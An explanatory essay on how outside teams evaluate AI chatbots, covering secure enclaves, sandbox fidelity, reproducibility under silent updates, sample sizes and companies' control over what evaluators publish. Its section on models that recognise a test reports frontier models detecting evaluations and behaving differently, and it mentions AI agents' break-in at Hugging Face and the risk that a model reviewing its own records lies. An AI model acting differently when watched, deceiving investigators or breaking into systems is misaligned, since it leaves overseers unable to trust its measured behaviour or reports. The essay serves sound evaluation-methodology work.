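Testers also need to keep their questions secret from the company. Questions it sees may end up in its training data, by accident or on purpose, and later scores will then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reports that the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on "semi-private" questions because they did not want to expose their fully private set.

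They compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars used signs such as speed and steering wheel position to detect an official test, and cut pollution only during the test. An AI company usually knows when a test is happening, so it could swap in a more cautious version of its system without having to detect the test.

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict precisely. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs from the evaluator. A **mutual privacy problem** exists when both pairs overlap:

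*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

For Lumen, the first overlap might contain the router's rules, which the team needs and the company wants to protect. The second might contain the team's transcripts, which the company wants to read to check that nobody is misusing the copy. Logging protects the company but shows it what the team is testing. A neutral third party could hold the logs if both sides trusted it and the company was willing to give up some control.

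Hiding the tests from the company may limit how much it can help the auditors. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead give auditors more information about the model. The auditors might waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would stay independent.

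A secret test is also hard for others to check. A team studying flattery could publish its method and most of its test conversations, and keep the rest hidden from companies.

### How an enclave can hide both

A secure enclave could hide the model from the testers and the tests from the company at the same time. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

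1. One side rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company. It can switch the machine off but can't look inside.
2. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Each side compares the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If it matches, the company sends in the encrypted model and the testers send in their encrypted questions.
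4. Both sides approve the code that will run. Either may black out parts of its own code, as long as those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The cloud company cannot read the enclave's memory. It would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to get at the contents.

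In 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute on the first attempt to use secure enclaves between an AI company and a government tester. The pilot protected no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that it used GPT-2, a small, freely available model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The testers could also see the model's full architecture. The process took 28 minutes, of which computation took 71 seconds. The two organisations spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, and the pilot was meant to examine how they reached that agreement.

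In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the replies.

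This was a large advance on GPT-2, but the testers still had to trust Google a lot. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the fingerprint. An enclave is meant to remove the need to trust the cloud company, which here was also the company being tested. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was too hard to rewrite with open-source parts, but it agreed to go ahead.

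The model was not Google's best, either. It dates from more than a year before the test, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*. It ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models would need a cluster of linked enclaves, which the team has not yet built. The enclave held the model and the software that runs it, and the paper mentions no user accounts, memory or router.

Companies could offer secure testing much more widely than they do now. Enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%, and the 2026 team found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. Companies also have little reason to hurry, since outside testing is mostly voluntary. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

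### Parts missing from the copy

A secure sandbox can still differ from the product. A team that judged the whole product from an incomplete copy would make what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". If the company left memory out of the sandbox to protect privacy, the team could correctly measure the 4% rate from the invented flaw report but miss the 23% rate with memory on. Leaving out a filter could make the product look more dangerous than it is.

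Long chat histories are harder to copy than filters. An invented user with a new account lacks the months of chats about work, family and recipes that shape how Lumen responds to a real user. The team could generate such a history before the test begins. Unlike the live app, a sandbox can run its clock fast and fit three months of daily conversations into an afternoon.

Testers also need a way to know that the copy matches the product. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary label, which would identify it without revealing how it works. The label helps only if the company applies it honestly.

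Enclaves may offer stronger proof. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs them. If Lumen's live service and its sandbox both produced such fingerprints, the team could compare them without reading the system prompt. But the company would have to run the live product in enclaves as well. Matching fingerprints would also not show that the two systems were the same in parts the fingerprints did not cover, such as what the app remembers about a particular user.

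### The dispute over election answers

A disagreement before the US midterm elections shows how much these details can matter. In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), about 14% of the answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 6% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

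Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the web version (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR).

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since voters use the app, not the API. But the web results are fairly direct evidence against it. Wang and colleagues found that answers through the API were slightly more accurate on average, so testing through the API would not normally make a chatbot look worse. However, their questions were not about elections, and a safeguard for voters might reverse the pattern.

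The strength of the reply depends on what "comparable" means. If the testers had asked 100 questions through each route and Claude had got a third wrong both times, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points. The app could still have been much more accurate. With 1,000 questions through each route, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing which election safeguards run on each interface and asking the same questions on both. Its own accounts do not address this. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations and describes safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) says those safeguards "pointed people to reliable sources", but a chatbot can link to a reliable source and still give the wrong registration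 deadline.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an exact copy of the product can behave differently if the model notices that it is in a sandbox. Some frontier models can now tell when they are being tested and have changed their behaviour as a result. When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

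Suppose Lumen recognises 60% of a team's conversations as tests and never affirms the delusion in those. In the rest, it affirms the delusion 10% of the time, as it does with real users. The team would measure a rate of 4% (0.4 × 10%), less than half the rate for real users. Running more conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

An enclave does not prevent the model from recognizing a test, because the model still has to read the questions that the enclave hides from the company. Some of the other controls could make a test easier to recognize, since an invented user may write too neatly or have no history, and a simulated tool may return suspiciously tidy results.

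The team could remove some of these clues by giving its users believable histories. It could also take real conversations that people had agreed to share, stop each one before a crucial reply, and let the copy continue. Reading the model's chain of thought would catch cases where it writes that the conversation may be a test, but a model may detect a test without writing about it.

### Checking the copy against the product

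The most practical check is to run the same conversations in the sandbox and the live app. If Lumen affirmed the delusion in 46 of 200 conversations in the app but only 20 of 200 in the sandbox, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the sandbox lacks something the app has, or the model has detected the test. The team could then look for a missing part, beginning with memory. If the two rates were close, the team could be more confident that its findings from switching parts on and off also applied to the product, at least for conversations of that type. The check requires permission to automate a few hundred chats on the live app, a modest request to make of a company that has already built a sandbox.

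Few research questions need both tight security and a highly realistic product, so the two goals conflict less than they seem to. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon needs tight security, since the testers may work with the safeguards off, but it rarely needs a user with months of chat history. Research on flattery needs that history and the full app, but usually doesn't need access to the weights. Some questions are harder, such as whether a particular training change made Lumen more likely to encourage lonely people to depend on it. Answering that could require the company's training records and realistic users in the same sandbox, and no pilot so far has combined them.

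## Whether findings can be reproduced when the product keeps changing

Suppose a university team reports that Lumen, with its memory on, agreed with a deluded user in 46 of 200 conversations. Six months later a second team runs the same test and gets 12 of 200. Lumen may have improved, the first team may have made a mistake, or the second may have changed something it thought trivial. If nobody can rerun the test on the version the first team used, Lumen's maker can choose whichever explanation suits it.

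People who say that a finding "reproduces" may mean any of three things:

| Aim | What stays the same | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | Snapshot, prompts, settings and scoring | Chance, an error, or a snapshot that was not really fixed |
| Repeat the study | Snapshot only; the prompts or testers are new | The finding depended on the wording or the testers |
| Recheck after an update | Prompts, settings and scoring | The product has changed |

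A journal editor who doubts a team's competence wants a rerun of the same test on the same version. A scientist asking whether memory contributes to delusions wants a repeat with different wording and different invented users. A parent deciding whether a teenager should use Lumen wants a recheck of the current version. Outsiders can't keep a live chat app from changing, so anyone who attempts a rerun may be doing a recheck without knowing it.

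### Why one prompt gets many replies

Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random. Programmers can switch this off through many APIs by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt doesn't always produce the same reply.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines traced why a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Its researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

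Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each addition rounds down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the arithmetic differently for large and small batches. The exact reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

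Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so they ran in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The method is slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

A company could offer this mode in a sandbox. If it also recorded the seed behind each random choice, a tester could replay an ordinary conversation word for word and show that a disputed transcript was genuine. The replay would need the same hardware and software. Replays also wouldn't help measure how often Lumen affirms a delusion, because 1,000 identical replies amount to one observation.

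### Versions that change or disappear

API providers typically offer "pinned" versions, whose names are supposed to keep pointing to the same model, but the service can still change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher who tested the model in those weeks might fail to get the same results later, even though the version hadn't changed.

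Sometimes the old model disappears entirely, as Transluce found in the chat apps. In January 2026 Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one twice its size.

Pinning a study to one model version helps only while the company keeps that version available. A study might take three months, peer review six and a rerun another three, so the company could withdraw a snapshot kept for less than a year before another team finishes checking the published result. The company could store the snapshot and load it for a week when another team asks, rather than run every old model continuously. For a study of the app, it would also have to store the system prompt, filters, router and memory software.

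### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known study of a changing chatbot, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 offered through OpenAI's API. They told both to think step by step and asked them whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Many users took the GPT-4 result as proof that the model was getting worse, and OpenAI employees conceded that performance on some tasks might have declined, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

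In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The study's first version had tested the models only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite", without either really checking. On a coding task, the June model had added explanatory text around its programs, and the study counted those programs as failures without checking whether the code was right.

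The later version of the study, which gives the figures above, mixes primes and composites and still shows the fall. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so half would be even, and the March model could tell that those were composite. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The June model also mostly stopped writing out its steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without the instruction to think step by step, the gap between the two snapshots was only about nine points.

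A rerun produced the same numbers, but a repeat with different questions did not support the original interpretation. In a talk later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this sensitivity to prompts as one of the hard problems in evaluating language models, because a tester may be measuring the wording instead of the model. They could make their case only because both snapshots were still running and the original team had published its data. At the time, OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months.

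The distinction between behaviour and ability is less reassuring for behavioural harm. A programmer whose prompts stop working can look for new ones, but a man who thinks his neighbours are contacting him by radio won't look for the wording that makes Lumen candid.

### The sample needed to compare two versions

Suppose Lumen gives a dangerous reply in 1% of a certain kind of conversation, and an update raises this to 2%. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed with each version is:

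*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the rise if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The team would expect about 23 dangerous replies from the old version and 46 from the new. With 200 conversations per version, it would expect two and four, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

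At Wang and colleagues' pace, 2,300 conversations of 20 turns each would take 38 days in a chat app. Lumen's maker could update the app again before the team had finished. The team would also need to have measured the old version before the update, since it may be unavailable afterwards.

Even at this size, if the rise is real and two honest teams each run the full test, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that only one will report a significant increase. A failed rerun would therefore be weak evidence against the original finding, and the teams would learn more by pooling their conversations.

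Reusing invented users raises the number of conversations needed. If a team runs 23 conversations with each of 100 users, and results for the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,300 conversations give about as much information as 720 independent ones (2,300 ÷ (1 + 22 × 0.1)). Using the same invented users on both versions would recover some of the lost precision.

### Detecting an update from the replies alone

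A team can find out far more cheaply whether a model has changed at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to two endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model), or to one endpoint at two dates. The tester then measures how alike the replies to each prompt are, position by position:

distance = similarity within sample A + similarity within sample B − 2 × similarity between A and B

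Suppose two old replies match at 50% of positions on average, two new replies at 54%, and an old and a new reply at 46%. The distance is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.12. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the 0.12, the tester shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the replies 1,000 times and recalculates the distance each time. If only four shuffles give a distance at least that large, chance is a poor explanation.

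The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model's weights or watermarking its text, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded that company.

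Later methods cost even less to run. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

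None of the 37 changes occurred on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which suggests that its pinned versions were fairly stable. But the team watched those endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, so by the rule of 3 the true rate could be as high as 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Microsoft's Azure service did show a change in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the host matters as well as the model's name.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Their 2026 method works without them. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply, because at temperature zero even a tiny change to the model can change which one it picks. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. One matched Together AI's announced switch of Mistral models.

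Other researchers have adapted the idea. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an agent picks each of its tools, which could expose a change that comparing short text replies would miss. A test in *DiFR* (2025) compares an API's replies with those from a copy of the model that the tester runs, so it suits open models but not closed products.

These methods can show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether users would notice, and new hardware can trigger them. Most of them also monitor the API, where a revision to the Lumen app's memory feature would not affect the reply to "x". The test from 2024 needs only text, so a team could try it on the app. At Wang and colleagues' pace, collecting 250 short replies would take five hours, compared with 38 days for the full 2,300 conversations. The team could run the test at the start, middle and end of a study to look for updates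 along the way, and run the full set only if the test detects a change.

### Graders that change

Large studies usually use another language model to grade the replies, and its maker may update that model too. Suppose Lumen's true rate of dangerous replies stays at 1%. The grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, so the team measures 1.4%. An update then makes the grader stricter, so it wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless replies. The team now measures 2.4% and reports that Lumen has got worse.

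The team can guard against this by saving every transcript and having the new grader score the old conversations as well. If the old version's rate also rises to 2.4%, the new grader caused the increase. The team should also compare a sample of the grades with human judgments each time.

### What programmes must provide and reports must state

Most published evaluations leave out details that another team would need. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this information. The form covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

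Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on advanced AI systems against the form. Only seven included details of the auditors' access, computing power or time, and only three disclosed anything about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. None included a statement of what would make its findings out of date. For Lumen, such a statement might read: "This result lapses if the maker changes the default model, the system prompt or the memory feature." Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire in much the same way. Such expiry conditions work only if the company announces those changes.

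Governments have begun to write similar advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, issued its first guidance in 2026. Its *Best Practice* tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model and the grader, and to record the version, provider and settings. It also warns that replies vary even at temperature zero and that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model. It does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, a category that would include most research on flattery. The network will pay particular attention to agents' abilities in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

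In a companion post published by ISED, Canada's industry department, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to report the grader's prompt and model version, and to include confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may not reflect a real difference.

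All this advice is for evaluators, but even a careful evaluator can't record a version number that the company conceals. The middle column below therefore includes recommendations for companies that go beyond those in these documents.

| Obstacle | What the programme must provide | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Random replies | Enough queries, and control over settings where possible | Number of independent conversations, settings, confidence interval |
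| Batching | A mode that gives repeatable results, for exact replays | Provider and any known details of how it runs the model |
| Silent updates | A version label and a dated log of changes to every part of the product | Time of each conversation, and results of any change-detection tests |
| Retired versions | A stored snapshot of the whole system, with a guaranteed end date | Exact version, and what would make the finding out of date |
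| Changing graders | Permission to keep transcripts | Grader's version and prompt, and its agreement with human graders |
| Private tests | A route for another team to run them | How the team built the test, with sample questions |
| Limited access | Written terms | Access level, time, funding and conflicts of interest |

The snapshot would be the most expensive for the company to provide and the most important for a rerun. The log of changes would be much cheaper and might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether an old finding still applies. Smaller teams may struggle with the paperwork, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. Readers also often can't verify what an auditor discloses.

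### Whether to publish the test

A second team can rerun a test only if it can get the questions, but publishing them lets developers train their models on them. ISED's post adds that a developer could use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, so withholding only a few offers little protection. It recommends withholding a large proportion but doesn't specify how large.

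Training Lumen on the published flattery test would benefit users if it made Lumen more candid with everyone. The danger is that Lumen would become candid only in conversations that resembled the test. Researchers can check for this by dividing the test conversations at random before publication and keeping one part secret. Suppose the next version affirms delusions in 1% of the published conversations and 4% of the secret ones. Because the division was random, the two parts should differ in difficulty only by chance, so the likely explanation is that Lumen has learned the test. By the same formula as before, the team would need about 420 independent conversations in each part to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

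Tests about biological weapons or jailbreaks may have to stay secret altogether. For tests of flattery, a neutral body could hold a secret set of conversations and run them for any team that asked. Every run through a company's ordinary API reveals the conversations to the company, so the body would have to replace the set from time to time. It could publish each retired set so that others could check the results that depended on it.

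## Who chooses the testers and controls what they publish

People who test a chatbot from an ordinary account can usually publish the results without asking anyone. Testers who work inside a company see far more, but the company chooses them and can often remove material from their reports. METR staff worked under such terms three times in the second half of 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the staffing and evidence for that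 assessment.

| | Investigation at OpenAI | Assessment of Mythos 5.1 | Assessment of Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 August | 1 September | 5 November |
| Time and staff | Three people, six days on site | 10 business days of API access | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks |
| Main evidence | Records OpenAI supplied, talks with nine researchers | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview | Internal data, about 15 interviews |
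| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in API credits | None | None, but free use of models |
| Company's power over the text | Could remove any non-public information | Could review and edit the summary | Could remove any non-public information |
| What readers learn about cuts | Whether any important cut went undescribed | That Anthropic could edit the text | Whether METR's findings depended on the cuts |

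### OpenAI's terms

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit, and OpenAI later invited them back twice.

The agreement listed seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs, so the investigators could say little about how well OpenAI had managed the agents.

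They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked its own researchers' access too, which was a sensible precaution after a break-in.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. When it did so, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe the cut. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the models' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

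They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they disclose that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it confirms that Bak-Coleman's worry about evaluators who depend on access is realistic. Readers can learn from a redaction statement that a company deleted something, but not how the need to be invited back affected what the writers wrote.

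### What Anthropic removed

At Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

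METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Readers can examine part of the case for these figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, its estimate was 1.4. Other evidence would help readers decide between the two estimates, but most of the best of it is missing.

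METR also reports that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, so removing ambiguous evidence does more damage than removing, say, an exact figure that everyone would read the same way.

Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from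 one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Promises and negotiations

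In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

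The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar these evaluators from working at another company at the same time.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

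Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

The public promises left room for this. OpenAI had qualified its promise in a document of 22 September, which also mentioned protecting confidential information and intellectual property, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Amodei's promise covered key findings. METR published its key findings about Anthropic in November, but couldn't publish most of the best evidence for them.

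The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who moves from one company to another could unintentionally pass on a valuable idea. But another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. METR's work at Anthropic is an example, because evidence of how AI speeds up research could also help a competitor speed up its own.

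The proposed precautions also have drawbacks. Staff might be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague were watching, and the Evaluator Forum asked in its open letter that evaluators be allowed private conversations. A ban on working at two companies at once could be even harder on a small field. METR has piloted risk assessments with five companies. Its work at Anthropic began on 12 August, and Wijk and Cotra were back at OpenAI on 15 and 16 August. A ban covering whole organisations would have forced METR to drop or delay one project, while a ban on individuals would have let it send different people to each company.

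### Accenture as evaluator

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to a news headline, Anthropic is paying the firm and concedes in its own announcement that this is not how evaluation should work.

Whether this arrangement leaves Faculty independent depends on the standard used. The Evaluator Forum's letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, so it could allow an ordinary fee. Faculty would fail METR's stricter policy of taking no payment for such assessments. The arrangement also fails the standard proposed in Tech Policy Press, which would bar direct commercial ties between a company and its assessors.

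The letter also rules out other significant business between a company and its evaluator. Accenture makes money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it matters how much of that work involves Claude. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The firm ignored signs of fraud. A large consultancy can withstand the loss of one evaluation contract more easily than a small non-profit can, but it may have more other business to lose if it offends the client.

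It is also unclear whether Faculty can publish without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it can approve or reject Faculty's reports. That would fall short of the letter's terms on redaction and be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing the contract, including the fee, any other business with Accenture and who has the final say over a report.

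One embedded firm is also fewer than the several that the letter calls for, though the word "first" suggests that others may follow.

### From access to evidence

In September, after the leading companies had promised access, Brookings asked how to make sure the results would be useful. The investigation at OpenAI shows why access alone does not ensure that.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents at work. To check how complete the set was, they looked for the agent that had written each of 15 messages about the attack, and found it for only three. After they pointed out gaps like this in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, which covered well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without the second visit, they would have described the incident from a selection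 that left out most of the agents responsible.

They also depended on an OpenAI model to read the records, which were far too long for three people to read themselves. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let its transcripts leave the company.

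A finding from inside a company is therefore strongest when the evaluators can check whether the company's records are complete, test their explanations and publish enough for others to judge. The OpenAI team checked the records and largely published enough, but it could not test its explanations because the main model was unavailable. METR had much more time at Anthropic but could publish less of its best evidence. Counting the evaluators a company had let in would not reveal either problem.

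### Four ways to choose the testers

Someone has to select the testers and settle any disagreement between them and the company about what to cut from the published findings. Separate bodies can do these two jobs.

| Who selects | Who can refuse a tester | Who settles a dispute over redaction |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | The company, within the terms of its contract |
| A pooled fund | The fund, or the company by denying access | The company, unless the fund's rules name someone else |
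| An independent intermediary | The intermediary, and the company too unless it has agreed to accept the choice | The intermediary, if both sides have agreed to be bound |
| A regulator | The regulator; the company can only object | The regulator, subject to the courts |

**Company choice** is fast. OpenAI signed its agreement with the investigators 16 days after the end of the period they studied, and they published within a month. Formal procedures would be unlikely to move that quickly. But a company can also refuse any tester it expects to be critical, and it never has to explain its choices, such as why METR got access to Mythos 5.1 before release when the UK's AI Security Institute did not.

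**A pooled fund** would pay assessors in place of the company being assessed. In the version Tech Policy Press published, each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, which would partly address the worry that industry would control the grants. The fund would choose the assessors and rotate them so that none stayed with one company too long. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

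A company could still refuse to admit the fund's assessor. The proposal says assessors must have sufficient access, but a voluntary fund could not force a company to provide it. The proposal also does not say who would rule on redactions. If the fund had paid for METR's work at Anthropic, Anthropic could still have made the same redactions.

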